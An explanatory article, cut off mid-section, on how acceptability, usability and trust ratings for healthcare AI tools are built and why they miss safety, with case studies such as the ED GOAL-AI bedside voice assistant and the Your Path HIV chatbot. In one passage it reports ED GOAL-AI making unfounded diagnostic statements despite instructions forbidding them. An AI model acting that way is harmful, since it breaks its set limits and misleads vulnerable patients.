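# Acceptability and trust ratings for AI tools in healthcare: how they are made, where they reach their ceiling, and what they say about safety

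## What the ratings are, and how one emergency department study used them

Acceptability and trust ratings are scores, usually from 1 to 5, that patients, clinicians or members of the public give a medical tool. Studies of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare collect them for chatbots that take a patient's history before an appointment, voice assistants at the bedside and programs that read scans. The ratings cost little to collect and are often among the first results published about a new tool. They record opinions, so researchers need other measurements to find out whether the tool gives correct advice, whether people follow it and whether anyone comes to harm.

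### Items, scales and scores

The basic unit is the Likert item, a statement or question with a fixed set of ordered answers. *Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare*, a survey, used the common form in which 1 means "strongly disagree", 3 "not sure" and 5 "strongly agree".

A Likert scale is several such items on one subject, combined into a score, usually by averaging. *Health literacy and attitudes toward clinical AI*, a survey in Istanbul, had four groups of items, on the benefits of clinical AI, intention to use it, trust in its information and ethical concerns. Agreeing with an ethical concern counts against AI, so the researchers reversed those answers, turning 5 into 1 and 4 into 2. They then averaged each group, and averaged the four group scores into one total. A respondent with group scores of 4, 4, 3 and 2 has the same total, 3.25, as one with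 3.5, 3.5, 3 and 3, although the first has ethical concerns and the second is close to neutral on all four subjects.

The labels on a rating scale matter as much as how the ratings are averaged. In *Empower Seriously Ill Older Adults to Formulate Their Goals for Medical Care*, Ouchi, George and colleagues (2019) tested a script for emergency clinicians in mock consultations. They used a scale from 0 to 10, on which 6 to 9 meant "somewhat acceptable" and only 10 meant "completely acceptable". The average was 7. A 5-point scale usually gives each of those phrases a single number, so converting one study's average into another's requires knowing the labels.

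### Six terms and a sore throat

Suppose a man with a sore throat describes his symptoms to his clinic's chatbot. The chatbot advises him to rest at home and call if he is no better in three days. Researchers could study six things about this exchange, and papers do not always distinguish them.

| Term | What it refers to | With the sore throat | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Whether he considers the tool appropriate | He thinks a chatbot is a proper way for a clinic to handle sore throats | Ask him |
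| Usability | How easily he can operate it | He could enter his symptoms and understand the reply | Ask him, or watch him use it |
| Satisfaction | How pleased he is with the experience | He liked how quick and polite it was | Ask him |
| Trust | His willingness to depend on it | He is willing to go by its advice | Ask him |
| Trustworthiness | The properties that would justify trust | The chatbot picks out the few sore throats that need a doctor today | Check its advice against diagnoses |
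| Reliance | What he does with the advice | He stays at home | Record what he does |

The definition of acceptability comes from *Acceptability of healthcare interventions* (Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis, 2017). It covers the people who deliver an intervention and those who receive it, including what they expect beforehand and what they experience. The authors examined 43 earlier reviews of acceptability and found that none explicitly defined it. Most had measured it by behaviour, such as how many patients dropped out, and others by feelings or opinions.

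Trust is a person's attitude toward a tool, while trustworthiness is a property of the tool. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) takes that distinction from philosophy and psychology and adds that both depend on the task. For example, the man may trust the chatbot about his throat but not about chest pain. Perceived trustworthiness, which falls between the two, is his opinion of how accurate the chatbot is. That opinion can be wrong because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, users may misjudge what a system can do.

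People can also rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI because it was easy to reach, anonymous and free of social consequences. Likewise, the man with the sore throat might stay at home because the clinic has no appointment before Friday, whatever he thinks of the chatbot. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, a medical survey that used only hypothetical choices, men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer instead of treating it trusted AI less than physicians but were very willing to engage with AI-assisted care.

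More trust is not always better. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, concludes that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgment. Good judgment depends on whether trust changes with evidence about the tool's performance, and whether the person's action fits the risk. Calibrated trust is higher when the tool is right and lower when it is wrong. The Jordanian survey defines its trust measure as "appropriately calibrated" willingness to rely on AI under clinical supervision. But its 25 items cannot show calibration, because they ask about AI in healthcare generally and not about specific advice that could be right or wrong.

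### Who rates, and when

People can rate AI without having used it, as they do in most surveys of the public and of patients. These ratings measure expectations. Developers also seek views before they build a tool, often through interviews. Northeastern Global News' *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care* reports that the team behind the emergency department study described below first interviewed 11 emergency clinicians. Ratings given after use reflect experience with the tool, though often from a single encounter.

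The choice of raters limits which questions researchers can sensibly ask. In *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence*, stroke survivors and healthcare professionals both rated answers to questions about stroke for reliability, empathy and comprehensibility, and rated their own willingness to use the information. Only the professionals rated accuracy and completeness. A patient can report that an answer seemed reliable, but usually can't check it independently.

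*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used nearly every kind of rater. It tested AMIE, a Google system that took patients' histories by text chat before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. One hundred patients completed a chat, and the analysis covered the 98 who then saw a doctor. Patients answered a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI before the chat, after it and after the appointment. Their attitudes became more favourable after the chat and remained so after the appointment. They also rated the conversation, mostly favourably, although neutral answers were more common on confidentiality and on honesty and trustworthiness.

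The doctors gave their ratings after the appointment. They completed 44 surveys where they had been able to read AMIE's material beforehand, and in 64% of these they agreed that they trusted the information. A separate panel of physicians scored the conversations, and then scored diagnoses and care plans from AMIE and from the clinic's doctors without being told which was which.

The study measured accuracy and immediate safety separately from the patients' ratings. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it on any of four criteria fixed in advance, including potential for clinical harm, but none had to be stopped. Eight weeks after the appointment, reviewers established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE had included that diagnosis in its list for 88 of 98 patients and had put it first for 55, which the patients' questionnaires could not have shown.

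### Why early studies collect ratings

Researchers run a feasibility study before any serious test of benefit to find out whether they can carry out the intervention at all. They check whether patients agree to take part, finish, and answer questions afterwards. Most feasibility studies are single-arm, which means everyone receives the intervention and there is no comparison group.

Pajka, Hasdianda and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of a Brief Intervention to Facilitate Advance Care Planning Conversations*, give a clear example that doesn't involve AI. Emergency clinicians held short scripted talks with 51 seriously ill patients to encourage them to plan their future care. The thresholds the researchers set for success included more than half of the patients completing the talk and more than half of the talks taking under ten minutes. Every patient completed the talk, but only 17 of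 the 51 talks took under ten minutes. The researchers still judged the intervention feasible, and a reader who disagrees can point to the threshold it missed.

Acceptability belongs in such a study because patients who find an intervention acceptable are more likely to stick to it, as Sekhon and colleagues note, and staff who dislike it may not deliver it as its designers intended. Sekhon and colleagues also call acceptability necessary but not sufficient for effectiveness. For example, a voice assistant can't help patients who refuse to talk to it, but it may not help them even if they enjoy talking to it.

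Later studies of the scripted talks show how a comparison group can change the conclusions. In the study by Pajka and colleagues, patients' self-rated readiness to talk to their doctor about end-of-life care rose from 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5. Ouchi, Lee and colleagues (2023) reported in *An emergency department nurse led intervention to facilitate serious illness conversations* that the same rating rose from 2.78 to 3.31 when nurses led the talks, but warned that their study was too small to detect differences in patient outcomes. *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults*, a later randomised trial with 141 patients, found that the nurse-led talks did not significantly improve patients' self-reported engagement in planning, though they did lead clinicians to document more such conversations in the medical records. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect,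 so the talks may have caused the earlier rises. But the rises may also have come from the emergency visit itself, or from which patients were well enough to answer the follow-up, and without a comparison group the earlier studies could not separate these explanations.

### ED GOAL-AI: 55 patients and five questions

The same line of work led to an AI version of the serious illness conversation, a structured talk in which a patient sets out values, goals and wishes for care. Emergency doctors often need that information within minutes but rarely have it. Only 37% of seriously ill older adults report ever having had such a conversation with a physician. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) built a voice assistant, ED GOAL-AI, to hold a five-minute version of the conversation at the bedside. They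 tried it with 55 older patients in the emergency department of a large North American hospital system.

The assistant runs on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open language model, which the team trained further on 500 synthetic conversations derived from transcripts of real ones. It asks five questions:

1. What does a good day look like for you?
2. What do you understand about your medical problems?
3. What matters most to you in your future care?
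4. Have you told the people closest to you what care you would accept if you got sicker?
5. What would be most important to you if time became short?

The assistant was designed to acknowledge each answer before moving on, and to give up to two follow-up prompts if the answer was short or unclear. It was instructed not to make any statement about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, and to refer medical questions to the clinicians.

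In this single-arm study, each patient spoke with the assistant once and then filled in a survey. The patients' average age was 74. Twenty qualified because of a serious illness such as metastatic cancer or heart failure. The other 35, who gave nearly two thirds of the ratings, qualified because of their age. Research staff approached patients with the treating clinician's permission and stayed during the conversation to fix technical problems and step in if necessary, but did not prompt the answers. A specially trained physician was available for anyone who became distressed.

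The primary outcome was acceptability, which the survey measured with four 5-point items: acceptability itself, respectfulness, clarity of the questions and ease of the conversation. Rahman and colleagues report the items separately instead of averaging them, so the differences between them are visible. Fifty-two patients (94.5%) chose "completely respectful". Over 90% gave one of the top two answers for acceptability, and the results for clarity were similar. Fewer patients, 36 (65.5%), gave ease of conversation the top rating, which Rahman and colleagues suggest may be because the end of life is difficult to talk about. Patients also rated how well they felt heard and understood, and the assistant's average was slightly lower than their own doctors', but the difference was not statistically significant.

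Forty-nine of the 55 patients (89.1%) completed the conversation. Of the other six, one asked to stop, one had to break off for clinical reasons, and four were cut off by technical failures. Two of those four conversations got stuck repeating a question, and one lost its audio. In the fourth, the assistant hallucinated, making fluent but unfounded diagnostic statements even though its instructions prohibited diagnostic content. Smit Desai, a co-author, told Northeastern Global News that the response was "not very nice" and that the researchers had to end the conversation.

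All four breakdowns occurred in the first 23 conversations, a rate of about one in six. The team traced them to a fault in the cache that holds the model's short-term record of the conversation. After the repair, the remaining 32 conversations had no technical failures, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

Those counts leave out another kind of failure. In several early conversations, seriously ill patients began to cry, and the assistant answered with phrases such as "I completely understand". Clinicians learn to avoid that wording because it claims an experience they have not had, and to say something closer to "I can only imagine". The research staff recorded these moments because they were present. The paper describes the hallucination as a boundary violation, not an ordinary performance error, and says that feasibility alone is insufficient.

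### Which answers count as "acceptable"

The paper gives two figures for acceptability. Its opening illustration states that 46 of 55 patients (83.6%) found the assistant acceptable. The results section reports over 90%, counting everyone who answered "somewhat" or "completely" acceptable. If both figures describe all 55 patients, "over 90%" means at least 50 people, so the two figures cannot come from the same count. The paper does not state a cut-off for the 46.

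The percentage of patients who rate a tool acceptable depends on which answers are counted. In an invented example, 42 of 55 patients choose "completely acceptable", 9 choose "somewhat acceptable" and 4 choose something lower. The result is 76% if only the top answer counts and 93% if the top two count. The denominator also matters, since 46 patients are 83.6% of the 55 enrolled but 93.9% of the 49 who finished.

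This also affects comparisons within the study. The 65.5% for ease counts only the top answer, while the figure of over 90% for acceptability counts the top two, so part of the gap between them comes from the difference in counting. Later accounts of a result tend to omit these details. Northeastern Global News repeated the figure of 46 patients and explained that they found the conversations appropriate and were comfortable taking part, but it did not specify which answers qualified. *AI workflows for serious illness conversations in ED*, a summary by team members Desai, Zhao and Rahman, gives no number and reports that most patients "found the interaction acceptable and felt heard".

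### Three questions the study leaves open

Because 52 of 55 patients already chose "completely respectful", a better version of the assistant could gain at most three more on that item. A version that handled tears well might score almost the same as one that handled them badly.

Every patient discussed the same hard subject with the same assistant, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two on the ratings. The 19 patients who did not give the top rating for ease may have been reacting to the assistant, the subject or both.

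The survey's design may partly explain why such high ratings coexisted with a serious failure, since none of its four items covered whether what the assistant said was true. Technical failures cut off four conversations, but at most three of the 55 patients did not choose "completely respectful", so at least one patient whose conversation was cut off still gave the highest rating.

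## Questionnaires that measure acceptability and usability

The standard questionnaires on acceptability and usability, like the ED GOAL-AI survey, do not cover whether a tool's statements are true. They also differ so much in content that two tools with "high acceptability" may have pleased people in quite different ways.

### Seven parts of acceptability

Sekhon and colleagues also proposed that acceptability has seven parts, or constructs, which make up the Theoretical Framework of Acceptability (TFA). To develop it, they grouped the measures that earlier reviews had used, then compared the groups with psychological theories of how people respond to illness. *Development of a theory-informed questionnaire to assess the acceptability of healthcare interventions* (Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis, 2022) turns the framework into a questionnaire with blanks for the intervention's name and what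 people do with it. In the table, the blanks are filled in for the sore throat chatbot.

| Construct | Meaning | Example item |
|---|---|---|
| Affective attitude | How the person feels about taking part | Did you like or dislike the chatbot? |
| Burden | How much effort it seems to take | How much effort did it take to use the chatbot? |
| Ethicality | How well it fits the person's values | There are moral or ethical consequences in using the chatbot. |
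| Intervention coherence | How well the person understands it and how it works | It is clear to me how the chatbot will help manage my sore throat. |
| Opportunity costs | What the person must give up to take part | Using the chatbot interfered with my other priorities. |
| Perceived effectiveness | Whether the person thinks it works | The chatbot has improved my condition. |
| Self-efficacy | The person's confidence that they can do what it requires | How confident did you feel about using the chatbot? |

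An eighth item, "How acceptable was the chatbot to you?", measures overall acceptability. Sekhon and colleagues added it because nobody knows how much each construct should count toward an overall judgment. Patients differ, for example, in how much effort they will put up with for a tool they think works.

None of the constructs covers safety. Suppose the man has one of the few sore throats that need a doctor the same day, and the chatbot tells him to rest at home. He liked the chatbot, found it effortless and understood its purpose. Using it took no time away from his work, and he has no moral objection to it. His throat feels better because he has taken a painkiller. He can honestly give the most favourable answer to all eight items. Perceived effectiveness comes closest to safety, but it measures his opinion of the benefit, and he cannot know what the chatbot missed.

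Sekhon and colleagues do not present the framework as a safety check. Citing a high score as evidence that a tool is ready for patients is a misuse of the framework.

### From 138 items to eight

To build the questionnaire, Sekhon and colleagues collected 138 items from 35 earlier papers. They discarded 107 that applied to only one intervention or would not work as questions, and wrote 34 new ones. Eight members of a university psychology group then rated how confident they were that each of the 65 items expressed each construct. Thirty-three items clearly matched exactly one construct, but none of these matched opportunity costs, so Sekhon's team wrote that item from their own definition. The team kept only one item per construct to make the questionnaire quick to complete, so if someone misreads the item on burden, there is no second one to correct the error.

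Sekhon and colleagues tested the questionnaire's wording on 20 people recruited through Twitter. Ten had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine and ten intended to, and all of them thought aloud as they answered questions about the vaccine. Nobody had trouble with the items on liking, effort, effectiveness, other priorities or overall acceptability. The item on moral consequences caused the most trouble, with five of the ten vaccinated people questioning its content. Some people also had trouble with the items on coherence and self-efficacy. Sekhon and colleagues thought afterwards that the self-efficacy item might have been clearer if it had named a specific action, such as booking the appointment.

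That advice matters even more for a chatbot. The question "How confident did you feel about using the chatbot?" could refer to typing in symptoms or to acting on the reply. One person may answer about usability and another about trust, but their answers will look the same in the results.

The word "acceptable" can be unclear. Samuelsson, Möllerberg and Neziraj (2025), in *The Swedish theoretical framework of acceptability questionnaire*, translated the questionnaire into Swedish and tested it on 11 healthcare professionals, four of whom found it hard to answer how acceptable an intervention was. The translators also asked five researchers whether each of the ten items, which include alternative versions of two, was relevant to acceptability. Only three items met the strict standard of agreement by all five. One researcher considered every item relevant, and another only three. Only one thought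 that liking or disliking an intervention was relevant.

Researchers have used the TFA questionnaire to compare AI with a professional. Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026), in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, had AI and a psychologist each translate and adapt therapy exercises for Arabic speakers. Acceptability ratings from 128 people, who did not know the source of each text, did not differ significantly between the two. But the raters had only read the exercises, so they were guessing when they answered the item on whether an exercise improved their condition. None of the eight items covered whether an exercise could make someone's anxiety worse.

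The eight answers were also only weakly correlated. Demetry and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.60. This statistic normally lies between 0 and 1, and it rises when people who answer one item favourably tend to answer the others favourably too. Many researchers want at least 0.70 before they add items into one score. A low figure is unsurprising here, since a person can find an exercise easy to read but useless, and it is a reason to report the constructs separately.

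### A shorter scale that measures approval

*Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures* (Weiner, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) presents the Acceptability of Intervention Measure (AIM), which is mainly for people who deliver care. It has four statements that mean nearly the same thing: the intervention "meets my approval", it "is appealing to me", "I like" it and "I welcome" it. Respondents rate each from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". The paper also presents separate scales for appropriateness and feasibility.

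The acceptability questionnaire began with 12 candidate statements. Sixty-three researchers and mental health professionals read these, mixed with other statements, and decided which of the three concepts each one expressed. They did not reliably connect "good enough" and "will do" with acceptability, so those statements were cut. "I have no objection" passed this test but was cut later because answers to it correlated poorly with answers to the other statements. All three phrases are close to what "acceptable" means in everyday English. The four remaining statements measure approval and liking, so a nurse who dislikes a new alarm but has no objection to it would get a low score.

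For the main test, 326 counsellors read one of six short stories about a therapist who was considering a new practice, and rated the therapist's opinion of it rather than their own. The four items had an alpha of 0.85. Some counsellors rated the same story again, typically about seven weeks later, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.80. Others received the opposite story the second time, and their scores moved in the expected direction. So the scale can detect an opinion that someone has clearly expressed. It was less able to separate acceptability from appropriateness. Scores for the two correlated at 0.77, though this figure was probably inflated because two stories were left out by mistake.

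Weiner and colleagues left for later whether high scores predict that staff will adopt a practice. Seven years on, Fehlberg, Stark and colleagues (2024), in *Blurring the lines*, still found little evidence linking these ratings to actual adoption. They also noted that the scale has no agreed pass mark, so researchers choose their own:

- *Acceptability and feasibility of a multicomponent intervention*, a pilot trial of heart attack care in Tanzania, used an average of at least 4, fixed in advance.
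- *Intravenous iron for anaemia in pregnancy*, a Nigerian study, added up the four answers and classed totals of 10 to 14 as moderate.
- O'Halloran, Sutton and Lane-Fall (2026), in *Challenges in measuring acceptability, appropriateness, and feasibility*, counted any score above 3 as favourable.

An average answer of 3.5 gives a total of 14. That score would count as favourable under O'Halloran and colleagues' rule, moderate under the Nigerian rule and a failure under the Tanzanian rule.

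O'Halloran and colleagues also found that some clinicians did not finish the scale. They surveyed staff of a children's intensive care unit about a proposed metronome for pacing breaths during resuscitation, and 107 people completed the survey. All but one of the unfinished surveys stopped at the grid that contained the AIM and its related scales. The reason is unknown, but staff may have been tired of statements they had seen in earlier studies or found them a poor fit for a technical device. If those who stopped were less keen on the metronome, the published scores are too favourable.

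### Digital health and technology acceptance

Haydon, Major and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Digital Health Acceptability Questionnaire*, used the TFA to write 19 items about telehealth. They tested the items on Australians in two versions, one about telephone appointments (644 people) and one about video appointments (425 people). After factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike, ten items remained in two groups of five. One group covers people's attitude to the service and whether it meets their healthcare needs, and the other covers their capacity to use it and the effort involved.

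The seven constructs had been reduced to two, and the ten items had an alpha of 0.91 for telephone appointments and 0.92 for video. These values indicate that the items are consistent with each other, but not that the questionnaire suits a chatbot, because the researchers tested it on telephone and video appointments. Patients can more or less take a doctor's competence for granted in a video appointment, but competence is the main doubt about a chatbot, and neither group of items covers it.

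The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) comes from an older line of research on office computing. Fred Davis published it in 1989 to explain why people take up some computer systems and reject others. Its two main factors are perceived usefulness, a person's belief that the system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use. Together they predict whether the person intends to use the system, and intention predicts use. *Technology Acceptance Model*, a summary of the measure, explains that the early research relied on people's own reports of how much they used a system. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, a study of an email system, recorded actual use instead.

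*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) compared eight such models, including TAM, and combined them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). UTAUT adds social influence, such as what colleagues think, and practical conditions, such as technical support. Venkatesh and colleagues tested the combined model but also called for better measurement of its core constructs.

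TAM and UTAUT have an advantage over the AIM because they were designed from the start to predict behaviour, specifically use. Buyers of an email system usually want more use, but more use of a medical tool that gives wrong advice means more patients receive that advice. Neither model can distinguish these situations unless users notice the errors and rate the tool as less useful. Researchers measure trust with separate scales.

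### The System Usability Scale

John Brooke's System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, for example that the system was easy to use. The even-numbered ones are unfavourable, for example that the person would need help. To calculate a score:

1. For each odd-numbered statement, subtract 1 from the answer.
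2. For each even-numbered statement, subtract the answer from 5.
3. Add up the ten results and multiply by 2.5.

Each statement therefore contributes 0 to 4 points, and multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. For example, a respondent might answer 5, 4, 4, 5 and 4 to the favourable statements and 2, 4, 2, 1 and 3 to the unfavourable ones. The favourable statements give 4 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 17 points, and the unfavourable ones give 3 + 1 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 13, so the score is 30 × 2.5 = 75. The score is not a percentage. Researchers usually treat 68 as average and 80 or more as excellent.

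The questionnaire mixes favourable and unfavourable statements to counter acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Someone who strongly agrees with all ten earns 20 points from the favourable statements and none from the unfavourable ones, for a final score of 50. On the AIM, where every statement is favourable, the same person gets the highest possible score. Mixing directions also helps researchers detect acquiescence, since a person who strongly agrees both that a tool was easy to use and that it was very difficult to use can't mean both. But some careful people will miss the change of direction and answer the opposite of what they mean.

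### Your Path: confident users who would need help

Mahlalela, Maboa and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptability, Usability, and Clinical Appropriateness of an AI-Powered Tool*, used the System Usability Scale (SUS) to evaluate Your Path, a WhatsApp chatbot that guides people through an HIV self-test and advises them on what to do next. They enrolled 100 adults in Gauteng province, South Africa, none of whom reported having HIV. They randomly assigned each person a mock result, positive or negative, and asked them to imagine it was theirs. Participants then went through a simulated self-test on a study phone and chatted with Your Path about the result for 10 to 15 minutes.

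The average SUS score was 81.6, above the usual threshold for "excellent", and half the participants scored 87.5 or more. The answers to the individual statements are more informative. The last column of this table applies the scoring rule to the published answers.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Disagreed | Average points (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it when I self-test | 95% | 4% | 3.7 |
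| 2. It was difficult to understand | 14% | 80% | 3.2 |
| 3. It was easy to use | 84% | 9% | 3.4 |
| 4. I would need help to use it | 34% | 62% | 2.5 |
| 5. Its features worked well together | 93% | 4% | 3.7 |
| 6. It is confusing because its answers vary | 15% | 80% | 3.2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it very quickly | 90% | 8% | 3.5 |
| 8. It was very difficult to use | 14% | 86% | 3.4 |
| 9. I felt very confident using it | 93% | 5% | 3.7 |
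| 10. I needed to learn a lot before I could start | 40% | 52% | 2.3 |

The chatbot Your Path would have scored 90 out of 100 on the favourable statements alone and 73 on the unfavourable ones alone. A questionnaire with only favourable statements, like the AIM, would have given it a more favourable result.

The answers about confidence and needing help contrast most sharply. Eighty-four people strongly agreed that they felt very confident using Your Path, and 25 strongly agreed that they would need help to use it. Since at most 100 people answered, at least nine strongly agreed with both.

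Acquiescence could explain some of this, but probably not all. People who agree with everything would lower the scores on all five unfavourable statements. Yet "very difficult to use" earned 3.4 points, the same as its near opposite, "easy to use", as would be expected if people answered consistently. The low scores are concentrated in the two statements about needing help and having to learn a lot first. It seems more likely that a sizeable minority felt confident during a session in a research office, with the phone and the instructions supplied, but doubted that they could manage alone, which is the purpose of a self-test. Language may also have contributed, since the chatbot worked only in English and some interviewees raised this as a problem.

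Much of this is hard to see from the abstract. It reports that 76% of people did not need assistance, but in the item table only 62% disagreed that they would need help. The average of 81.6 is correct, since calculating it from the item table gives the same figure.

Statement 6 comes closest to measuring the quality of the chatbot's answers, but it combines two claims. A person who noticed that the answers varied but was not confused by it would have to disagree, so the 80% who disagreed may include people who saw inconsistent answers. None of the ten statements covers whether the answers were right. Participants knew their mock result before they opened the chat, so the study could not show whether Your Path would help people read a real test correctly or lead them to misread it. Before and after the chat, the researchers asked participants about their plans to seek HIV services, but most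 people's answers were already high at the start.

### What the health workers judged

The study also included 25 health workers: 15 HIV counsellors, nine nurses and a health coach. Each read two transcripts of participants' chats, along with the AI's summaries of them, and then gave an interview of about half an hour. They didn't use the chatbot themselves.

Users and health workers disagreed most about warmth. A 35-year-old woman who used the chatbot said it "was so warm, it was full of emotions". Five of the 25 health workers thought it offered too little counselling before the test and seemed robotic. One pointed out that the chatbot can only answer the text and can't see a patient's emotions in their eyes and body language, as a counsellor in the room can. Several users liked the chatbot because nobody was looking at them. A 43-year-old woman said she would not have asked a clinic nurse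 the same questions, for fear of being judged. Mahlalela and colleagues suggest that the two groups expected different things from counselling, which seems right. A conversation also feels warmer when the replies are to your own questions than when you read it afterwards as a professional.

The researchers sorted these comments under five of the TFA's seven constructs and reported none under opportunity costs or self-efficacy. Comments from the people who thought they would need help would probably belong under self-efficacy.

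The paper concludes that Your Path was "clinically appropriate", based on interviews with health workers. They discussed whether the guidance was clear and accurate, the emotional support was suitable and the summaries captured the user's main concerns, and most were satisfied. Their opinion is more informative than the users' answers on these points, because they know what the advice should be. One approved of the chatbot telling a participant to have a positive self-test confirmed at a clinic, which is the correct next step.

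Each health worker read two transcripts, for a total of 50 readings, so together they saw at most half of the 100 conversations. The paper reports no count of errors in the ones they read. If one conversation in 20 contained a serious mistake, a health worker who read two at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. Before the study, the team had compared simulated conversations with counselling guidelines. Making the same comparison for all 100 study conversations, and counting wrong or missing advice, would have tested clinical appropriateness much more directly.

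## Questionnaires that measure trust, and how well they predict behaviour

Trust questionnaires are more relevant to safety than acceptability or usability questionnaires, because people who trust a tool should be more likely to act on its advice. But in a 2026 test with AI health advice, trust predicted behaviour only weakly. The best of three trust measures accounted for about 12% of the variation in whether people followed the advice, and following wrong advice counted the same as following right advice.

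### Twelve statements about a machine

The most common trust questionnaire predates today's AI. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it for the US Air Force and described it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and a journal published it in 2000. Its names include the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, the Trust in Automation Scale and, after its first author, the Jian survey.

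Jian and colleagues wanted to base the questionnaire on what people mean by trust rather than on a theory. They started with 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and earlier questionnaires, and revised the list with the help of seven graduate students of English or linguistics. Then 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people each compared every pair of the 30 most relevant words, 435 pairs in all. The researchers grouped the words that people considered similar and wrote a statement for each group. "Cruel" and "harm", for example, led to a statement that the system's action will have a harmful outcome.

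This produced 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive".

Expert reviewers criticise this method in *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University collection of questionnaires. The participants rated words, but the questionnaire consists of statements. The reviewers found no account of how the words became statements, and could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and said it still needed a test of whether people rely on a machine less and give it lower ratings as it gets worse.

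### One score or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites, so researchers could reverse the distrust answers and average all 12 answers into one score. The evidence was that the more closely people connected a word with trust, the less they connected it with distrust. The correlation was about −0.95, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship.

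But that correlation compares words, so it shows only that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings. It doesn't show that anyone who doesn't distrust a machine must trust it. The man with the sore throat may have no suspicions about the chatbot and still not want to depend on it.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the survey on people's opinions of AI. They showed 1,485 Americans two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one of the two working well and the other failing. The failing chatbot answered, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A single score described people's answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust described them much better, though not perfectly.

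The averages for the accurate chatbot help explain why. It scored 4.57 out of 7 for trust and 2.31 for distrust. If the two were exact opposites, a distrust score of 2.31 would go with a trust score of 5.69. People found little to distrust in the chatbot, but they trusted it only moderately. Scharowski and colleagues recommend always reporting separate scores for trust and distrust.

Using a single score may also make a tool look better than it should. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the survey's answers are skewed toward positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The scoring could be part of the reason, because reversing the distrust answers counts people who are merely reluctant to call a machine deceptive as people who trust it. Reversing those answers and averaging all 12 would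 raise the accurate chatbot's score from 4.57 to about 5.0, and the failing one's from 2.00 to about 2.5.

An experiment in McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, fits this explanation. People read about an AI assistant that had recommended a phone plan with poor reception and too little data. Those who answered all 12 statements gave it an average of 3.45 out of 7, while those who answered only three of the trust statements gave it 2.66. But for an assistant that had recommended a good plan, the averages were similar, at 5.05 with 12 statements and 5.22 with three.

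The survey can still detect bad AI, since the failing chatbot and car scored far below the ones that worked. But those failures were obvious, and spotting one of them only required knowing that 50 is less than 5,000. Few patients could tell that a chatbot had misjudged a sore throat.

### Trust or perceived trustworthiness?

In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) take up Schlicker and colleagues' criticism that most trust questionnaires measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust itself.

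Seven of the 12 statements in the Jian survey describe the system, for example as reliable or deceptive, and only five describe the respondent. One of those five, "I am familiar with the system", isn't about trust, because people can be familiar with a machine that keeps breaking down. This statement had the weakest relationship with the total score in the data from McGrath and colleagues.

The distinction matters because people sometimes follow advice from a tool they have a low opinion of, as the man with the sore throat might if his clinic had no appointments.

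In practice, though, opinions and willingness are hard to separate, because people mostly decide whether to trust something by judging how trustworthy it seems. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, deliberately measure trust through the factors that influence it. Their 16-item questionnaire is for non-experts who use medical AI, such as a cancer prediction program. One item covers whether people understand the system well enough to predict what it will do next time. The researchers collected ideas from earlier studies, an online survey and focus groups. Experts and members of the public then reviewed the items before a larger survey, which used a 7-point scale.

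Larasati and colleagues also point out that trust does not always lead to action, and say researchers should measure the two separately. A questionnaire like theirs can help developers find out why people distrust a tool, for example because they don't understand it. It is probably less suited to predicting whether someone will follow a particular piece of advice, as Kopka and colleagues set out to do.

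### TAIGHA: ten statements about one piece of advice

The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice scale, or TAIGHA, measures how much people trust or distrust advice they have just read, rather than AI in general. Kopka and colleagues defined trust as willingness to follow the advice because you expect it to help, and distrust as avoiding it because you expect it to harm you. Each has a thinking part, such as expecting better health, and a feeling part, such as reassurance or worry.

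The researchers gave these definitions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, which wrote 60 candidate statements. Software then compared their meanings and removed those that were nearly identical or did not group consistently with others, which left 28.

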